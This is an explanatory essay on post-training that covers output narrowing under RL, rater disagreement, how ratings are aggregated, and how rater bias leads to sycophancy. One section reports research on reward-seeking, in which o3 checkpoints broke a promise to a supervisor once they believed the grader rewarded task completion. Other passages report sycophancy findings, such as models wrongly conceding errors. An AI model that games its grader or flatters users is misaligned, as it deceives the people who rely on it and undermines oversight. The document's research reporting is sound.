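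Models can write additional tasks, and some systems let one copy of a model set problems for another. Li and colleagues point out that these tasks still need curation, because something has to decide which answers are right. One system uses a program that runs code, and another uses a majority vote among the model's own attempts. Majority votes can become less reliable as the problems get harder. Generated collections can also become less varied over successive rounds, when each new set inherits the habits of the model that wrote the last one. Experts can describe unusual cases from practice that this process may never produce.

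### How RL favours common methods

A verifier that checks only the final answer rewards every right answer equally, whatever method produced it. In principle, training could therefore keep sound methods in the same proportions. The best policy under the standard objective multiplies the probability of every right answer by the same factor, so a method that starts out three times as common as another stays three times as common.

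But training approaches that policy in small steps, which favour whatever is already common. Suppose that a model solves a geometry problem with coordinates in 60% of its attempts and with a classical construction in 20%. Both methods always work, and the other 20% of attempts are wrong. In the simplest model of training, each of these three options has an adjustable score that determines its probability, and an average step changes the score in proportion to

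probability of the option × (its reward − average reward)

The average reward is 0.8, so the score for coordinates rises by 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12. The score for the construction rises by only 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, because the policy uses it a third as often. By the time wrong answers have fallen to 1%, the policy uses coordinates about 90% of the time and the construction about 9%, down from 20%, even though the construction never failed. A penalty for moving away from the starting policy counteracts this drift. Real networks don't keep a separate score for each method, so the exact numbers would differ.

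Researchers usually track narrowing through entropy, which is the sum of −p × log p over all the options, where p is the probability of each option. Raising e to the power of the entropy gives the effective number of options. This is 1 if the policy always does the same thing, and 3 if it chooses evenly among three options. In the geometry example, the effective number of sound methods falls from 1.8 to 1.3. Entropy collapse is the extreme case, in which the policy's attempts become nearly identical. These attempts tend to receive the same score, which leaves GRPO with no score differences to learn from.

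Training logs normally record entropy over the next token, which is only a rough guide to the variety of methods because a model could phrase one method in many ways. *Don't Mask the Environment* (2026) examines whether agents should learn to predict their environment's responses before RL. Two versions of its 8-billion-parameter agent reached the same reward, even though their entropy diverged early and stayed apart. The version with the second-highest final entropy solved 22 test tasks, while another version solved 24. The difference is small, but it gives no reason to think that more entropy is useful in itself.

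### New abilities or old ones used more often

RL clearly makes models better at solving problems on the first attempt. Researchers disagree about whether it gives them new abilities or makes them use existing ones more reliably. They often study this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. For a single problem, this is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance that any one attempt succeeds.

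Suppose a model solves problem X in 30% of attempts and problem Y in 5%, and RL changes these rates to 90% and 0.1%. Its average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 17.5% to 45%. With 64 attempts at each problem, though, its average chance of solving a problem at least once falls from 98% to 53%, because it has almost stopped using the approach that worked on Y. Li and colleagues cite work suggesting that RL with verifiers may largely redistribute probability among solutions the starting model could already produce.

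Several results from 2026 support the same conclusion. *Reshaping Reasoning in LLMs* reports that RL changes how often the model uses each reasoning pattern, mainly through its choices at a small number of critical tokens, while each pattern's success rate stays fairly stable. Beam's developers found that reward stopped rising at the pass@k ceiling, roughly the level the model could already reach by taking the best of several attempts.

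*Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* compares RL with fine-tuning on another model's reasoning chains, using nine pairs of models, each a base model and a version trained to reason. The researchers built hybrids by adding internal signals to the unchanged base model to switch on particular kinds of reasoning, and training a classifier to decide when to use them. If a base model already has the skills and only needs to learn when to use them, the hybrid should perform nearly as well as the trained version. The hybrids closed about 76% of the performance gap between the base and trained models when the training was RL, but only 11% when it was fine-tuning on another model's chains. This suggests that fine-tuning had added kinds of reasoning the base models lacked.

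The other side of the dispute argues largely from longer training. *Some Interesting Papers on RLVR*, a forum overview by a writer who favours the concentration view, lists *ProRL* as a likely counterargument. According to that paper's full title, prolonged RL "expands reasoning boundaries".

The 2026 results favour concentration, but the distinction is less sharp than it sounds. Suppose a proof needs ten steps and the starting model gets each one right half the time. It would complete the proof about once in 1,000 attempts. If RL raises the success rate on each step to 95%, the model completes the proof about 60% of the time. The model could already do each step, but a user would reasonably say that it has learned to prove something it couldn't prove before.

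RL can't reward a method that never appears in any of the model's attempts. Developers who buy expert data could therefore gain more by having an expert demonstrate an unusual approach before RL than by having them write another answer key. Demonstrating several sound approaches to the same problem might also slow the model's drift towards a single one, though none of these experiments tested that.

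### Raters who prefer the familiar

For open-ended requests, such as a poem or a list of ideas, much of the narrowing appears to come from human comparisons. In *Verbalized Sampling*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) attribute it to typicality bias, raters' tendency to prefer familiar text. They drew the idea from well-established findings in cognitive psychology and confirmed the tendency in existing preference datasets.

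A language model provides a convenient measure of familiarity, because it gives typical text a higher probability. Suppose that the reward for an answer y is

reward = quality + α × log π₀(y)

where π₀(y) is the probability of the answer under the starting policy and α is the weight that raters give to familiarity. The best policy multiplies each starting probability by e^(β × reward). Since e^(αβ × log π₀) is the same as π₀^(αβ), the trained probability is proportional to

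π₀(y)^(1 + αβ) × e^(β × quality)

If all the answers are equally good, training raises their starting probabilities to the power 1 + αβ and rescales them. For example, three equally good opening lines for a story might start with probabilities of 50%, 30% and 20%. With α = 0.2 and β = 5, the power is 2 and the probabilities become about 66%, 24% and 11%. With β = 20, the power is 5 and the probabilities become about 92%, 7% and 1%. Without typicality bias, α is zero and the probabilities do not change, whatever the value of β.

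The bias behind this can be hard to notice. With α = 0.2, the most common opening line gets only 0.18 more reward than the rarest, so by the Bradley-Terry formula raters would choose it in only about 55% of comparisons. Yet at β = 5, it goes from 2.5 times as likely as the rarest line to more than 6 times. Recruiting a wider range of raters would help only if they find different things familiar.

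Judge models are unlikely to remove the problem, since they also tend to favour text they find easy to predict. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely changes how strongly it prefers predictable writing when it acts as a judge.

Some preference for predictable text is also justified. The same paper cites earlier work in which the quality of generated text fell at both ends of the likelihood range. Raising the temperature, which makes a model choose less likely words more often, was only weakly related to how novel people found the text and more strongly related to incoherence. Researchers can therefore show that raters are biased only by comparing answers of similar quality.

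Other evidence links narrowing to training on preferences. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) summarises an experiment in which fine-tuning preserved the variety of a model's answers but training on comparisons reduced it. After the training on comparisons, the model's answers to a given question all had essentially the same meaning for between 40% and 79% of the questions in the TruthfulQA test. That isn't necessarily a fault, because the questions are factual and good answers to them should agree, just as every answer to the patient on warfarin should advise against ibuprofen.

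Demonstrations can also narrow what a model writes. According to the same paper, researchers traced one open model's tendency to write about lighthouses and a character called Elias to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

If training has made some answers less likely without removing them, a different prompt may bring them back. Zhang and colleagues propose Verbalized Sampling, which requires no training and asks the model for a probability distribution over possible answers instead of a single answer. But *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) found it no better than a plain request for many answers. On simple questions with many valid answers, GPT-4o gave 92.8% of the valid answers when simply asked for up to 100, and 77.6% with the original Verbalized Sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92.4% and 89.3%. With either prompt, the models could give far more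 answers than a user would see by asking once for a single answer.

### Do different models give the same answers?

Users could also get variety by consulting several models, unless those models give similar answers. Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) tested this with more than 70 models in *Artificial Hivemind*. They collected about 26,000 open-ended requests from real conversations with chatbots, picked 100, and had each model answer each one 50 times. They then turned every answer into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and measured how similar the embeddings were, on a scale where identical answers score 1.

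When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity among its answers was above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models were nearly as similar, with averages of 0.71 to 0.82. Two of Alibaba's Qwen models wrote an identical motto for a self-help page, and DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o both described a set of phone cases with the phrase "sleek, without compromising". A sampling method intended to increase variety reduced the most extreme repetition, but 61% of pairs of answers still scored above 0.8.

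In the paper's best-known example, Jiang and colleagues asked 25 models for a metaphor about time. When they plotted the answers in two dimensions, the answers formed a large group around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver".

In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) re-examined these results with 15 newer models and some of the original data. They object that the similarity scores lack a suitable baseline. Jiang and colleagues compared answers to the same request with answers to unrelated ones, which have little in common. But two answers to the same request share a topic and a format even if their ideas differ. When Schaeffer and colleagues measured pairs with a shared topic and format but different ideas, 20–32% scored above 0.8. The original same-request pairs did so two to three times as often, so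 some repetition remains after correcting for this baseline.

They also found more than two groups of metaphors. Of 750 answers from the newer models, 80.5% mentioned a river, 18.4% a sculptor, 16.4% a pickpocket and 13.6% a weaver, and some used more than one. In the original data they examined, rivers appeared in 90.2% of answers and weaving in only 3.3%. "Two clusters" was therefore wrong, but the same image in 80–90% of answers is still very little variety for a request with countless possible answers. Time was also among the least varied of the 12 topics they tested.

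Neither team collected answers from people. If most people asked for a metaphor about time also wrote about rivers, the models would be reproducing a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues leave open whether the "hivemind" is real, but they found that changing the prompt reliably increased variety. This weakens the case that only new training can fix the problem.

The same narrowing could affect expert data. If a developer uses several models to suggest rubric criteria or draft tasks, the models' suggestions may overlap heavily. Experts who then edit these drafts would start from similar ideas, whichever model they used.

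### Varied training can also favour seeking reward

More variety in training tasks is not always an improvement. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026), an Apollo Research paper with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, presents a mathematical framework for why some traits become more common during RL. The framework predicts that, for a fixed amount of computing, more varied training favours strategies that work across many environments. One such strategy is to work out what the grader will reward and do that.

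Variety in training environments favors general habits over skills that help in only one environment. Suppose a developer can run 10,000 attempts, spread evenly across environments. The model gets 1,000 attempts to learn each environment's particular skills if there are 10 environments, but only 10 attempts if there are 1,000. In both cases, it can practice a habit that helps everywhere in all 10,000 attempts. Such habits include careful checking, but also looking for clues about how the grader works.

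*Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a toy model. Even if reward-seeking reasoning is very rare at the start, enough variety in training can make it dominant by the end. In the toy model, each tenfold drop in how common the reasoning is at first multiplies the variety needed by a roughly constant factor.

Evidence also suggests that reward-seeking grows in real training. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) examined versions of OpenAI's o3 from different stages of an RL run without safety training. The researchers fine-tuned each version on invented documents that described what its grader rewarded, then gave it a task that it could complete only by breaking a promise to its supervisor. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time if the documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task, and 9% if they said it rewarded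 honesty. For an earlier version, the figures were 40% and 24%. The model therefore became more responsive to what it believed about the grader, but the experiment does not show that varied tasks were the cause, because it compared stages of a single run.

The prediction is not a good reason to buy narrow data, because a narrow dataset leaves gaps and also gives useful general skills less of an advantage. But it does make accurate scoring more important as the range of tasks grows. A model that seeks reward behaves differently from one that tries to do the task only when the grader rewards something other than what the developer wants, as happens with faulty answer keys or incomplete rubrics. Developers who buy tasks in many new fields will probably find it hardest to hire enough experts to check them.

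## When raters disagree, whose judgement should the model learn?

A developer with enough qualified experts still has to decide what to do when they disagree. Most developers take a majority vote or an average. That makes sense if the minority is mistaken, but some disagreements have other causes, and a vote can't resolve them.

### Why raters disagree

Suppose two doctors grade the same reply to the patient on warfarin, and only one passes it. The other may have made an error, such as misreading the dose, and pointing it out should resolve the disagreement. Or the question may be unclear. If it doesn't say whether the patient has liver disease, the doctors may have made different assumptions about how much paracetamol is safe, and adding that fact should bring them to agree. Or they may understand the reply equally well but disagree about good practice, in which case more facts about the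 patient might not change either doctor's mind. For example, one may think an AI model should name a safer painkiller, while the other thinks it should send anyone on warfarin to a pharmacist.

In HealthBench, physicians disagreed more when a conversation was unclear, but not when the medicine itself was uncertain. Borgohain and Mariathas report that physicians split on 28% of the unclear cases and about 13% of the others.

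People also disagree with themselves. The same paper cites a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice. For samples with atypia (abnormal cells that are not clearly cancer), the second diagnosis matched the first only 53% of the time. Developers can measure this inconsistency only by giving some items to the same rater twice. No physician marked the same HealthBench case twice, so nobody knows how much of the disagreement between its physicians reflects lasting differences of opinion.

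### How often experts agree on professional work

OpenAI's *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) covers an unusually wide range of jobs. Professionals from 44 occupations wrote tasks based on their own work, such as legal memos, slide decks and engineering designs. Other experts in the same occupation then compared a model's work with a professional's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took more than an hour on average.

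A grader's verdict scores 1 if the model's work is better, 0 if the professional's is better and 0.5 for a tie. Agreement between two graders is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a tie and a win count as half agreement. The experts' agreement averaged 70.8%. Picking winners by coin toss would give 50%, and choosing at random among the three verdicts would give 56%. If every comparison had one right answer and the graders erred independently, 70.8% would mean that each grader was right about 82% of the time.

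Unclear instructions probably explain little of the disagreement, since graders considered 89% of the tasks well specified. The graders also judged style, layout and appearance, on which professionals can reasonably differ. They agreed most about the weaker models, because that work was easier to tell apart from a professional's. Agreement would therefore tend to fall as models improve, which is when developers most need graders to distinguish small differences in quality.

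OpenAI also built an automatic grader from GPT-5 that agreed with the experts 65.7% of the time. Agreement was lower on work by capable OpenAI models, probably because models tend to rate their own writing more highly.

Agreement between raters varies from task to task, even within medicine. *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI* (2026) reports that physicians agreed 77% of the time on one set of clinical cases and 88% on another. Claude Opus 4.6 agreed with the physicians slightly more often, at 82% and 91%. However, the three leading judge models in the study also disagreed with one another when scoring the same answers with the same rubric.

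### Three psychiatrists and 360 replies

Experts agreed much less in a study of mental health AI. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI*, Jafari, Rust and colleagues (2026) asked three certified psychiatrists to rate AI replies to invented messages about problems such as depression and psychosis. After a 90-minute training session with a detailed rubric, each psychiatrist rated 360 replies from 1 to 5 on eight qualities.

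The researchers measured reliability with the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in ratings that reflects real differences between the replies. For a single psychiatrist's ratings, it ranged from 0.09 to 0.30 across the eight qualities, and anything below 0.40 counts as poor. Some of the largest disagreements were about suicide and self-harm.

In interviews, the psychiatrists described different priorities. Expert A asked first whether a reply could hurt someone. Expert B cared most about whether it would lead the person to seek help, and thought a safe but cold reply might not. Expert C looked for cultural awareness and a clear statement of the AI's limits.

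This affected their ratings of how well replies set boundaries. C gave 332 of the 360 replies a 2, because very few reminded users that they were talking to an AI and not a professional. A was satisfied if a reply suggested professional help and didn't claim to be therapy. C gave a 2 to 96% of the replies that A gave a 4, and averaging those two scores gives a 3, which represents neither expert's view.

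Jafari and colleagues conclude that the psychiatrists disagreed on principle and that averaging cannot resolve this. That seems right about whether an AI must always identify itself, but some of the disagreement probably came from the rubric. If the rubric had included a separate item for whether the reply contains a reminder that it comes from an AI, all three would probably have agreed on that item. The developer could then decide once whether to require the reminder, instead of each psychiatrist applying their own rule 360 times.

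Adding raters would improve the statistics without settling the dispute. If one rater has reliability r, the average of k raters has reliability

kr / (1 + (k − 1)r)

The psychiatrists' overall reliability was 0.27 for one rater, which gives 0.53 for the average of three and 0.77 for the average of nine. Researchers usually call 0.77 excellent, but here it would mean only that the developer had a precise estimate of a compromise between psychiatrists who disagreed.

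The same formula makes studies easier to compare. *Large Language Models Versus Physicians in Traditional Chinese Medicine* (2026) reports reliability of 0.75 to 0.94 for the average of five experts' ratings. For one expert, that corresponds to 0.37 to 0.76, still well above the psychiatrists' figures. *Skill-Augmented AI Agents for Medical Research Analysis* (2026) reports a reliability of only −0.15 for two experts who rated the overall quality of AI-written cancer research. The sample was very small, but their ratings differed by 0.67 points on average, more than the 0.39-point improvement under study.

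### Majorities and better-informed minorities

Even when a question has a right answer, a majority vote can be a poor way to find it. Suppose answers A and B are equally likely to be better before anyone votes, and three raters make their mistakes independently. A specialist who is right 90% of the time prefers A, while two generalists who are each right 60% of the time prefer B. The majority vote picks B, although A is 80% likely to be better.

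If A is better, the chance of these three votes is 0.9 × 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.144. If B is better, it is 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.036. The first figure is four times the second, so A is 80% likely to be better, although it lost the vote 2–1. Outweighing the specialist would take six such generalists, all voting for B.

The result assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If the two generalists learned from the same textbook and always give the same answer, their two votes provide only as much evidence as one, and the probability of A rises to 86%.

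Developers rarely know how reliable each rater is. A method that Dawid and Skene published in 1979 estimates this from the raters' votes. It starts with a provisional answer to each question, such as the majority's, and measures how often each rater matches these answers. It then recalculates the answers, giving more weight to raters who matched more often, and repeats both steps until the results stop changing. The method needs no answer key, but if most raters share a misconception, it can treat their answer as correct and rate a specialist who knows better as unreliable.

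### Learning whom to trust during training

Newer methods estimate reliability while the model is training. Ghiasvand, Beliaev and colleagues (2026), in *REALM*, treat each label as a mixture of knowledge and guesswork. If e is a rater's expertise, K is the number of possible labels and p is the probability that the model gives to a label, then the probability that the rater chooses this label is

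e × p + (1 − e) / K

Training adjusts the model and every rater's e together to make the labels that people actually gave as likely as possible. This reduces a rater's influence when guessing is a better explanation for the label. For example, if there are two possible labels and a rater picks the one to which the model gives a 5% chance, the label has 47% of its normal influence on the model when e is 0.9, and 2% when e is 0.2.

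The researchers tested REALM on three sets of real crowd labels in which quality varied widely between workers, using language models with 250 million and 780 million parameters. REALM beat the best alternative by an average of 2.9 percentage points. In one set, workers had judged whether Wikipedia comments were personal attacks. With a single label per comment, REALM raised the smaller model's accuracy on this set from 84.7% to 92.4%. With all the labels for each comment, REALM reached 93.5%, compared with 84.9% for a majority vote and 91.6% for Dawid and Skene's method.

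These conditions favoured REALM because the researchers deliberately combined the best and worst workers. REALM made almost no difference on a fourth set, which came from trained raters of similar quality. The method also assumes that every item has one true label, that mistakes are random guesses, and that a rater is equally skilled at every item within a task. A cardiologist who also labels questions about skin diseases would violate the last assumption.

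REALM could underrate frontier experts because it partly judges raters by how well they match the model. An expert who knows something the model doesn't could at first look like someone who is guessing. If several experts agree, the model can learn from them, but a lone specialist might lose influence.

Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization (RGPO) applies a similar idea to comparisons. In *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*, Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) use Dawid and Skene's approach to estimate how often each rater correctly recognises a better answer or a tie. RGPO drops the comparisons it classifies as ties and gives the rest more weight when reliable raters agree, so a 5–0 vote counts for more than a 3–2 vote.

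The researchers combined RGPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. They used 10,461 comparisons by 227 people, some of them experts in the relevant field. On Arena-Hard, a test in which a judge model compares a model's answers to difficult prompts with GPT-4's, an 8-billion-parameter Llama model scored 46.6% with the combined method and 43.7% with ordinary DPO. A Qwen model scored slightly lower with the combined method (77.1%) than with ordinary DPO (78.2%).

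RGPO classified 29% of the comparisons as ties, compared with 12% for a simple vote, so part of the gain may come from discarding doubtful comparisons. Just removing the comparisons raters felt least confident about raised the Llama model's score to 45.2%, about half of the gain.

RGPO also assumes that each comparison has a true preference behind the conflicting votes. The researchers describe this as a statistical device, not a claim that only one answer can be correct. But in practice, a rater who consistently holds a minority view will receive a low reliability score, just like a careless one. Neither RGPO nor REALM can distinguish between the two using only the votes.

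### One score for two groups

Ordinary reward models are trained without data on who made each comparison. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call such information hidden context, because it affects the choice but isn't given to the reward model. They imagine an AI assistant that helps students apply to American colleges. Most of its users come from well-off families and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, which helps low-income students pay for college. For the others, the grant may be the most important thing the assistant could mention.

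Suppose 80% of raters prefer answers without the grant and 20% prefer answers with it. By the Bradley-Terry formula, the reward model learns to score answers that mention the grant 1.39 points lower. If the policy initially mentions the grant in half its answers, training with an optimisation strength of β = 1 reduces that share to 20%. With β = 3, which lets training move the policy further from its starting point, the share falls to 1.5%, even though one user in five still needs the information.

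Comparisons also don't show how much each person cares. Suppose a mention makes the answer 1 unit less useful to well-off students and 10 units more useful to low-income students, who are 20% of users. Including it then makes the answer 1.2 units more useful on average (0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 1). But raters would make the same choices if both groups cared equally.

The conflict disappears if the reward model is given the student's income, because it can then score the same sentence differently for different students. That doesn't help when raters disagree about how to treat the same user, as the psychiatrists did.

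When raters disagree, training combines their judgements by a rule that the developer may not know about. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that a standard reward model ranks answers by their Borda count, which is the average share of comparisons that each answer wins against the others. Their proof assumes unlimited data and an equal chance of comparing any two answers. Suppose that 60% of raters rank three answers A, B, C and the other 40% rank them B, C, A. Answer A wins 60% of its comparisons. Answer B beats A only 40% of the time but always beats C, so it wins 70% on average. The reward model therefore scores B highest, although most raters rank A first.

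That may be a reasonable compromise, because B is nobody's last choice. But if the developer had never shown raters answer C, A would have won. Raters can also gain by lying. If A's supporters falsely claim to prefer C to B, B's average falls to 40% and A wins.

*Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) makes the general point that every method of learning from preferences amounts to a voting rule. Choosing a different rule doesn't remove every difficulty, because majorities can contradict one another. Suppose three equal groups of raters rank three answers ABC, BCA and CAB. Two-thirds of raters then prefer A to B, two-thirds prefer B to C, and two-thirds prefer C to A, so no set of scores can match all three majorities. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a proof that such cycles become almost certain as the number of raters grows.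 It also cites a proof that reward models follow majorities if only one person labels each comparison, so the conclusions depend partly on how developers collect the data.

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) ask in *Distortion of AI Alignment* how much users could lose when training fits one reward model to all of them. In their model, each answer is worth between 0 and 1 to each user, and users are more likely to choose answers they value more. If users pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 99% of the time, and each user makes one comparison, no training method can guarantee more than about 39% of the best possible average value.

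Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for a policy that no other policy would beat on average in direct comparisons, comes close to this limit. Training with an ordinary reward model can do far worse when it also penalises movement away from the starting policy. These are worst-case results and don't measure how much real users lose.

Siththaranjan and colleagues suggest having the reward model predict a range of scores for each answer. Developers can treat a wide range as a sign that raters would probably disagree. The researchers tested this on data in which some raters had chosen the more helpful reply and others the less harmful one. The model detected the conflict even though the data didn't identify it. Scoring answers by the low end of their range also made the reward model much less likely to prefer answers that comply with jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass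 a model's safety training.

### Who the raters are

If raters differ in what they want, the choice of raters partly determines how the model behaves. OpenAI was open about this when it described InstructGPT in 2022. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) quotes the company's researchers as saying they were "aligning to our preferences". When hiring, they favoured people who agreed with them at least 75% of the time. Anthropic's researchers, by contrast, mostly let crowd workers decide for themselves in 2022 what "helpful" and "harmless" meant.

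Several projects have since recruited a broader range of people. PRISM, which Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues released in 2024, recorded conversations that 1,500 people from 75 countries had with 21 language models. It linked each person's ratings to their background and stated values, so researchers could study who preferred what.

Recruiting raters with different values isn't enough if the answers they choose between are too similar. Meta's 2025 Community Alignment project surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found that their preferences varied much more than the answers of 21 leading models. If both answers to a question about family duties stress personal independence, a rater who values obedience to parents can't express that by choosing one. Meta therefore had models produce deliberately different answers and collected almost 200,000 comparisons of them.

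In 2023, Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared language models' answers to American opinion surveys with the public's. OpenAI's models trained on human feedback answered more like liberal, well-educated and high-income Americans than the base models did. *Reward Model Perspectives*, a 2025 paper by Elle, found that reward models matched the views of several demographic groups poorly. Neither result proves that the raters held the opinions the models expressed, because pre-training data and written instructions also shape a model's opinions.

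Raters may influence a model's vocabulary too. After ChatGPT appeared, words such as "delve" became much more common in scientific abstracts. One popular explanation is that AI companies hired many raters in African countries such as Nigeria, where "delve" is more common in formal English. In 2025, Juzek and Ward identified words that a Llama model used more often after post-training, and found that people tended to prefer versions of a text that contained them. This supports the view that human feedback encourages models to overuse certain words, but it's weaker evidence that a regional variety of English is responsible. A direct test would give the same pairs of texts to raters from several countries and compare their choices.

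### What raters are supposed to contribute

Whether any of this is a fault depends on what the developer wants from raters. Coyne distinguishes three roles. Raters can extend the designers' judgement to cases the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can have authority, meaning that their decision binds even designers who disagree, because of whom the raters represent.

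| Role | Whom to recruit | What disagreement means |
|---|---|---|
| Extend the designers' judgement | People who judge as the designers would | Someone has misunderstood the designers |
| Give evidence about facts | Experts in the subject | At least one rater is probably wrong |
| Give evidence about opinion | A representative sample, or people who know the community well | The community is divided |
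| Hold authority | A random, representative sample | The group needs a fair way to decide |

Reliability weighting suits the second row, where a right answer exists. It would be a mistake in the last two rows, because giving dissenters less weight there distorts a survey or takes away part of a vote. Removing raters who often disagree with the majority would be a mistake there for the same reason.

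Coyne recommends choosing the raters' role separately for each question. For the warfarin reply, doctors should judge whether the dose is correct. A company can decide for itself whether its assistant sounds cheerful or neutral, but it should ask a sample of patients whether a phrase would offend them. Coyne reserves authority mainly for questions on which reasonable people persistently disagree, such as whether a model should take a position in a political controversy.

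A representative group can still lack diversity. If a minority makes up 1% of the population, a random panel of 100 people has a 37% chance of including none of its members. That may be acceptable in a vote, but not when the developer wants to learn how an answer could cause harm, since the missing people might be the only ones who would notice the problem. It then makes more sense to recruit from the minority deliberately.

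Coyne warns that a developer may present its raters as independent experts or as representatives of the public while training them to agree with the company, which would make the developer appear less responsible for the model's behaviour than it is. Raters have real authority only if the developer accepts decisions it dislikes, and few developers have offered to do so.

After splitting up the questions, the developer must still decide how much each answer counts when, for example, the most accurate reply is also the most offensive. Coyne suggests asking which of the three roles should settle that question too. In the psychiatrists' dispute, a developer could ask more clinicians how reminders that a reply comes from an AI affect people in crisis, and then ask a panel of the public whether to require the reminders.

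## How does a rater's bias become a model's behaviour?

Suppose the patient on warfarin writes, "I think ibuprofen is fine at normal doses, isn't it?" The correct answer is no, but a sycophantic model would agree. Sycophancy means going along with a user's claim, preference or self-assessment when correction is needed. Raters can cause it by choosing agreeable answers slightly too often. The reward model then learns to score agreement higher, and RL makes agreement more common.

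### Do raters prefer answers that agree?

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found sycophancy in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

To see whether raters were responsible, the researchers examined 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, a collection of crowd workers' choices that Anthropic had used for training. GPT-4 compared each pair of replies on 23 features, such as which reply was more truthful and which better matched the user's beliefs. A statistical model then estimated how much each feature mattered when the others were equal. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently one of the best predictors of a rater's choice, but raters also favoured truthful replies. No single feature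 changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

A preference for agreement isn't always a bias, because users are often right. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, a study from Meta, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) therefore used a judge model to assess both whether each user's claim was valid and how far each reply agreed with it. The judge's verdicts matched people's on about 92% of test items. The table shows how often raters preferred the more agreeable reply.

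| Dataset | Raters | More agreeable | Equal | Less agreeable | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Crowd workers | 35.5% | 39.6% | 24.9% | +10.6 |
| Chatbot Arena | Visitors to a public site that compares models | 28.4% | 51.8% | 19.8% | +8.6 |
| Community Alignment | People in five countries | 15.8% | 69.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 |

The gap was often largest where agreement was appropriate, for instance when the user had stated a true fact. When the user was wrong, the direction of the gap varied by dataset. On invalid claims about morality or personal relationships, it was +23.4 points in Chatbot Arena, +3.4 in HH-RLHF and −2.3 in Community Alignment. So raters do lean modestly towards agreement, but how much depends heavily on who is rating and what the conversation is about. These figures also don't control for the replies' other qualities, so some agreeable replies may have won because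 they were better written.

A reward model can learn a bias even when raters' choices are well founded. If users in a dataset are mostly right, raters will properly reward agreement with them, and the reward model may learn to favour agreement even when the user is wrong. Bhattacharjee and colleagues raised this possibility but did not train a reward model to test it.

### From choices to a reward gap

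The Bradley-Terry formula converts a lean in raters' choices into a difference in reward. If raters choose the agreeing answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally good in other respects, the reward model learns to score agreement higher by

ln(0.6 / 0.4) = 0.405

That is a fairly strong bias. The largest effect that Sharma and colleagues found for any feature was about 56%, which would give a gap of 0.241.

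Real answers differ in more than one way, so Shapira and colleagues proved a more general result. It covers every pair of answers to a prompt containing a false claim in which one answer endorses the claim and the other corrects it. If P is the share of raters who choose the endorsing answer in a pair, the average reward gap between the two kinds of answer equals the average of ln(P / (1 − P)) over the pairs. The proof assumes unlimited data and preferences that fit the Bradley-Terry model.

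This average can favour one kind of reply even when raters choose the other kind more often. Suppose 90% of the replies endorsing ibuprofen only tell the patient that it is fine, and raters choose these over a correction 60% of the time. The other 10% also urge the patient to double the dose, and raters choose these only 1% of the time. Endorsing replies win 54% of all comparisons. But the strong rejection of the double-dose replies outweighs the mild preference for the rest, making the average gap 0.9 × 0.405 − 0.1 × 4.595 = −0.09, so the reward model scores corrections higher on average.

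### What optimisation does with the gap

The best policy under the standard objective weights each answer by e^(β × reward). Suppose a model endorses a false claim 30% of the time before RL, and rewards differ only by agreement. The table shows how often it endorses the claim afterwards.

| β | Raters choose agreement 56% of the time | Raters choose agreement 60% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (start) | 30% | 30% |
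| 1 | 35% | 39% |
| 3 | 47% | 59% |
| 5 | 59% | 76% |
| 10 | 83% | 96% |

The raters disagreed with the correct answer only slightly more than half the time, but the trained model can endorse the incorrect claim most of the time.

The table leaves out any reward for accuracy. If raters' preference for correct answers added 0.5 to the reward for a correction, that reward would be 0.095 higher than the reward for an endorsement, and training with β = 5 would lower the share of endorsements from 30% to 21%. Whether RL makes a model more sycophantic therefore depends on whether raters' preference for agreement or for accuracy is stronger on a given prompt.

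Shapira and colleagues give an exact formula for the change that covers both cases:

change in the share of endorsing answers = p(1 − p) × (m₁ − m₀) / Z

Here p is the starting share, m₁ is the average of e^(β × reward) over endorsing answers, m₀ is the same average over correcting answers, and Z is the average over all answers. In the 60% example with β = 1, m₁ is 1.5, m₀ is 1 and Z is 1.15. The share rises by 0.21 × 0.5 / 1.15 = 0.09, from 30% to 39%.

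The factor p(1 − p) is small when the model is already sure of its answer. A model that endorses a claim 1% of the time would endorse it 1.5% of the time after training with β = 1, and 7% of the time with β = 5.

The averages m₁ and m₀ give extra weight to high rewards, and this extra weight increases with β. The average reward gap therefore reliably predicts the direction of change only when optimisation is weak. In the ibuprofen example, corrections have the higher average reward, but the share of endorsing replies rises from 30% to 37% with β = 1 and to 75% with β = 5. Training nearly eliminates the replies that recommend a double dose and makes the ones that only reassure more common.

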